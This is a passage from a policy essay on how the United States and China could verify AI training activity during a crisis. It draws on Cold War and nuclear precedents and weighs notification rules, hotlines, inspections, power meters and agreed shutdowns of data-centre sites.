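Ten years later, the danger was a false alarm. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters rehearsed the steps toward using nuclear weapons. Relations with Moscow were already very bad. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence had been running Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was about to attack. Its agents had long lists of indicators, such as lights on late at defence ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. Some agents reported signs that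 they didn't find alarming themselves, because their headquarters had asked for them.

During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, learned of unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. Nobody outside Moscow knew how frightened the Soviet leaders were. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders hadn't really expected an attack. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that they might have, and historians still disagree.

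These cases undermine any claim that counting weapons reveals what a rival intends. But in both 1973 and 1983, observers knew what the tanks and aircraft could do and were unsure mainly about what leaders would decide. With a secret training run, they would be unsure about both the system's capabilities and the leaders' decisions. Soviet experience with RYaN also suggests a danger in writing indicator lists for AI. Warm data halls and silent researchers are common in any ordinary month, so an officer assigned to report them will always find many.

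### Is a nuclear programme a better comparison?

Uranium enrichment resembles AI training more closely than a missile deployment does. Both need large facilities and skilled staff, both can serve civilian purposes, and both worry outsiders long before there is a weapon. In both cases the last step can also be short, so a government that waits for it before acting may have very little time left. A plant that has enriched uranium to 60% has done nearly all the work needed to make weapons-grade material. Turning DeepSeek's V3 model into R1 added about 5% to the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours that V3 had taken.

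States have also attacked nuclear programmes preventively, as Israel did at al-Kibar, and might attack a data centre for similar reasons. Inspectors have worked inside foreign nuclear plants for decades, so the IAEA is an obvious model for an AI agency.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. They argue that states accepted nuclear inspections because nuclear energy is a narrow field with its own buildings. An inspector in a power plant learns little about the country's tanks or its other industries. An AI inspector, however, would probably need access to a model's algorithms and training data.

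This seems right for judging how dangerous a model is, but too pessimistic for simpler questions. A power meter or a re-run of selected records could help inspectors check whether a site was training, without giving them the code. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible because companies lead the work and want publicity, which would make AI easier to follow than a secret bomb project. The recent speed-up at Anthropic is some evidence against this assumption, since several of the models involved were unreleased.

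Nuclear inspectors also track physical quantities. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Moving uranium doesn't create more of it, so even the material that the agency has lost track of in Iran is a limited amount in some definite location. A model can be duplicated, so inspectors who lose track of one copy could end up looking for fifty.

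The nuclear measures are stable too, although the equipment has become easier to hide. Early American plants enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which took enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. Centrifuges do the same work with about a fiftieth of the power, which helped Iran put its Fordow plant inside a mountain. That improvement took about 30 years, from the first diffusion plants in the 1940s to the first commercial centrifuge plants. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed to train a given AI model by a factor of three each year, training will become 50 times more efficient in about three and a half years.

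## What could governments arrange before a crisis?

A year before a crisis, governments could spend months negotiating inspections, power meters and the rules for both without anyone fearing a missile strike. If Washington and Beijing instead improvised these during a crisis, and a meter in Inner Mongolia stopped sending data two days after inspectors installed it, they would have no agreed way to find out why.

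### Notice of large training runs

Each government could tell the other in advance about any training run above an agreed size, say 10²⁶ FLOP, including the site, start date, planned compute and expected finish. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. China has no such treaty with the United States, but it warned Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

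On the fourth day of the Taiwan crisis, American analysts who saw every hall warm up would first check the list of notices. A run declared three weeks earlier would be an ordinary explanation for the heat, but if the company had declared nothing, the analysts would have a precise question to ask. A government could still disguise a dangerous run as an ordinary one, but it couldn't have invented the notice during the crisis.

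Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. The Vienna Document, a set of rules for armies in Europe and Central Asia, requires 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops. Western governments accused Russia of splitting big exercises into smaller ones and calling others surprise drills, which are exempt. AI companies could split training runs in the same way, and much post-training would be too small to require declaration. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took less than a 400th of the chip-hours needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

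### A hotline with engineers on it

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI hotline would need engineers on duty at both ends, because two presidents couldn't settle a technical question such as why a data hall in Inner Mongolia was warm. The engineers would need to know the declared sites and to have agreed in advance how to read the meters. An American engineer could then ask about the heat in the morning and have the company's explanation, with power readings, by the evening.

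China has sometimes not answered American calls during a crisis. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador couldn't reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Engineers might be easier to reach if they exchanged routine messages every day and had standing permission to answer questions from an agreed list. Without that permission, they would have to wait for approval from the same leaders who weren't answering.

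### What counts as alarming?

The two governments could also agree on which events would require an explanation. The list might include a meter that stops reporting for more than an hour, chips leaving a declared site, or an undeclared site that draws more than 10 megawatts. Agreeing on which events would not require one, such as warm data halls or a postponed model release, would help just as much.

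Under the Vienna Document, a country can ask another to explain unusual military activity and should get an answer within 48 hours. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used this rule to ask Russia about the troops on Ukraine's border. Russia gave no explanation and invaded 13 days later. The rule couldn't stop a government that had decided on war, but it might help two governments that fear each other and would rather not fight.

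### Quick inspections and undisturbed satellites

If the two sides arranged inspections before a crisis, American inspectors could already have visas when it began, and Chinese engineers could already have taken apart and approved their instruments. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, required only 32 hours' notice before inspectors landed, and they named the base they wanted to see after they arrived.

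Arranging verification before a crisis would make it faster and, more importantly, would let inspectors check past training. If the operator had been handing over hashes of its records every day, inspectors could choose a sample from the past month and have it re-run, which they couldn't do in an improvised inspection.

Each side could also promise not to dazzle or jam the other's satellites, and not to build covers over cooling equipment. In the first days of a crisis, this would keep the campus in view and make any interference easier to interpret. The promise would be much harder to keep once either side wanted to hide its fleet from the same satellites.

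### Why a switched-off site is easier to check

The Americans would have to find out what the campus's chips were computing to test Beijing's claim that it was only serving users. Verification would be much easier if both governments agreed to switch off certain sites for a few days, because a site's heat shows whether its chips are on, even though training and inference produce the same heat.

The table applies this to the campus with 100,000 chips and 174 megawatts of IT power. It assumes that an idle chip draws 10% of its maximum power and the equipment around it draws half of its own maximum. It also assumes a switched-off campus may still use 5 megawatts for pumps, lighting and security.

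| What the operator declares | Power reading | Chips that could secretly run at full speed | Time for them to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 174 MW | 100,000 | 2.9 days |
| All chips on but idle | 47 MW | 27,000 | 11 days |
| All chips off | 5 MW | 2,900 | About 100 days |

An agreement to leave the chips idle would therefore be weak. The operator could cut the power to 73,000 chips and train on the other 27,000, and the meter would show the same total as if all 100,000 were idle. An agreement to switch everything off would remove most of the power available for hidden training. Even a 5-megawatt limit may be too high, because it could power 2,900 chips, which could match R1's post-training in about two days. If the pumps and lights had their own circuit and the halls could use only half a megawatt, the same training would take three weeks.

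If a data center shut down, a meter on its grid connection would register the drop in power within seconds, though inspectors would also have to check for generators on site. A thermal satellite could confirm the shutdown only once the cooling water had lost its warmth and the satellite had passed over in clear weather, which might take a day or two, or longer under cloud. Inspectors could lock the main switches in the off position and put numbered seals on them.

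The operator would find it hard to hide a running campus, because it would have to either release the heat or store it. Storing one day's heat by warming water by 10°C would take about 360,000 cubic metres of water, enough for more than 140 Olympic swimming pools.

An agreed shutdown also makes warm halls much stronger evidence of a dangerous project. In the earlier example, finding every hall warm raised the chance of such a project only from 5% to about 10%. If innocent operators left their halls running in only 1% of agreed shutdowns, the same finding would raise the chance from 5% to about 81%.

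### What a shutdown would miss

A shutdown of declared sites could leave hidden ones running, and satellites can't rule out secret sites with tens of thousands of chips. Chinese companies have also been renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models, according to the Associated Press story *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, published by WPXI. A pause that covered only sites in China would leave those chips running, so the pause would have to cover all the chips a company used, wherever they were.

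In November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions on such rentals. This may reduce Chinese training abroad, but some of the work could move to sites inside China, where Washington has no influence over the site owners.

Serving customers during a pause is a harder problem. If banks and hospitals depend on a model, its owner can't switch off every site that runs it. The two governments could pause only the largest campuses and move the customers elsewhere, but inspectors would then have to check that the remaining sites weren't training models. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can only do inference, so that companies could keep serving customers. They list this among the projects that need an early start.

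A pause also comes too late for a finished model that the company has already copied elsewhere.

### The Taiwan crisis with these arrangements in place

Suppose both governments had agreed to all this a year before the crisis.

- **Day 4:** American analysts see that every hall in Inner Mongolia is warm. There is no notice of a run on file, so the American engineers ask why. Their Chinese counterparts reply that evening that a new product has brought in many customers.
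- **Day 5:** Washington doesn't believe it and requests an inspection. Beijing requests one in Texas.
- **Day 6:** The two presidents agree to switch off both campuses for seven days. By evening, each meter reads less than 5 megawatts.
- **Day 7:** Inspectors seal the main switches and choose 1,500 of the past month's records to re-run. A satellite finds that the halls have cooled.
- **Day 11:** The Chinese coastguard ship and the American destroyer collide, as before.
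- **Day 12:** The meter in Inner Mongolia stops reporting. A satellite pass that night shows that the halls are still cold.

The silent meter is now much less alarming because the campus can't train a model while its halls are cold. In the original version, the halls were supposed to be running, so the Americans couldn't tell a broken meter from a deception. The pause hasn't resolved anything about Taiwan. It also hasn't shown that the company was telling the truth about its customers, but the re-run records may do so by the end of the week.

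### Which earlier agreements survived bad relations?

In two agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification or deliberately hide weapons from them. Late in 1975, infrared beams from the Soviet Union hit American warning satellites. Some people suspected lasers, but the Pentagon concluded that the beams came from fires on gas pipelines. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that the Americans had put over missile silos during construction, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

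Later treaties repeated the ban on interference, so it lasted until New START expired in February 2026. Both countries depended on satellites, which did not require either to admit inspectors.

The nuclear risk reduction centres have also lasted. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set them up in 1987, one in Washington and one in Moscow, and officers on duty day and night exchange notices in a standard format. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the system to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it said it would still give notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Launch notices take little effort, and each side has a selfish reason to send them, because it doesn't want the other to mistake a test for an attack.

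The Open Skies Treaty did worse. It took effect in 2002, and its members made more than 1,500 surveillance flights. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. The United States had excellent satellites of its own, so it lost less from its withdrawal than its smaller allies did.

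New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year on each side. Both governments stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions and visa rules made it too hard for its own inspectors to reach the United States. The two governments still kept exchanging data and notices about their missiles until early 2023.

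Inspections seem to be the easiest measure to lose, because each one requires visas, flights and a host willing to admit the inspectors. An interruption that begins for harmless reasons can also become permanent if relations worsen before inspections resume. An AI agreement would be more likely to survive if satellites and automatic notices could handle some of the verification without inspectors. But China wasn't a party to any of these arrangements, so they are weak evidence of how it would behave.

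### The US-China channel

The United States and China have taken a small step toward such arrangements. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). President Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

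The U.S. and Chinese accounts of their AI talks are almost the same. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would happen by November. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would happen in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text didn't use it.

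The two governments also present the talks differently. Bessent stressed openness between the two leading AI powers. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman linked the talks to Beijing's wish for the United Nations to be central to governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first dialogue had already taken place as part of trade talks that month. Officials from the two countries had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tying the channel to trade talks may be a weakness, because a government that wanted to show its anger over Taiwan might suspend those talks first. The nuclear centres, by contrast, have their own staff and agreement.

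Neither government has explained how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements left out who would staff it and what would follow an alert. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November talks to cover such questions, including what counts as a major risk, how quickly each side must report an incident, and what happens if it doesn't.

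As described so far, the planned US-China AI incident channel is for accidents and attacks, so it might not cover a busy data centre. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, technology analyst Paul Triolo, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. He thought the channel could stay useful in tense times if it protected sensitive information well enough.

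Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. China's summary promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

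It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published by 聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group, reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December. By then they were quarrelling over chips, and Beijing had called the new limits on rented computing "economic coercion". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

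### More ambitious agreements

The 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence goes much further than a communication channel. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites that inspectors could monitor. The Inner Mongolia campus could exceed the training limit in seven hours. Such a treaty would make a mutual pause almost unnecessary, but two governments that haven't agreed who would answer calls on a crisis channel are a long way from signing it.

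In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards for making military AI recognisable, which could include watermarks that others could check. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems and outsiders could lose access to valuable markets. In the Taiwan crisis, such standards might help the Americans judge whether the Chinese military had taken over the campus. They would help less with a general-purpose model, which a company could train for its customers and later hand to the military.

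In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he also calls for openness about each side's intentions, better intelligence and protection against attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, which would give both sides time to adjust. Parts of his plan may conflict, though. Hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which he suggests to protect them from a first strike, would also make it harder for a rival to confirm that they were switched off.

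### Would a pause favour one side?

President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks it would help China catch up, according to Sedensky. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that some Chinese experts, suspicious for the opposite reason, used a forum in Hong Kong to reject calls for a slowdown from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them, Gong Ke, said science and the market should set the pace, rather than powerful people with their own interests, but he supported mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

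A pause could benefit either side, depending on what it allows. If companies are allowed to keep installing chips, the faster builder gains. Between September and November 2026, the Abilene campus added enough capacity to cut a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from 19 days to 14. If research continues, the trailing side can study its rival's published models while the rival cannot train the next one. The side with more chips also pays more. At $2 per chip-hour, a day's pause would cost about $49 million at a campus with Abilene's capacity, ten times as much as at the one in Inner Mongolia.

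These differences matter a lot over a year but very little over a week. A company that is six months ahead before a seven-day pause will still be about six months ahead afterwards, since both sides can restart from their checkpoints. The greater risk is that a short pause becomes a long one, as happened with the New START inspections. The agreement could therefore let both campuses restart automatically unless both governments chose to extend the pause.

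Scher and Thiergart say the United States might not need a deal if export controls and very strong security kept its lead intact. It could then control the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while. But this would give Beijing even more reason to fear AI training in Texas.

Transparency would still help spies, though some arrangements would reveal much more than others. Notices of training runs would disclose a company's schedule, and regular calls would help each side identify the other's experts. Inspectors who re-ran training from the records would come close to the company's most valuable secrets. Checking a shutdown would require much less access, because inspectors could read the meter and seal the main switches at the substation without entering the data halls.
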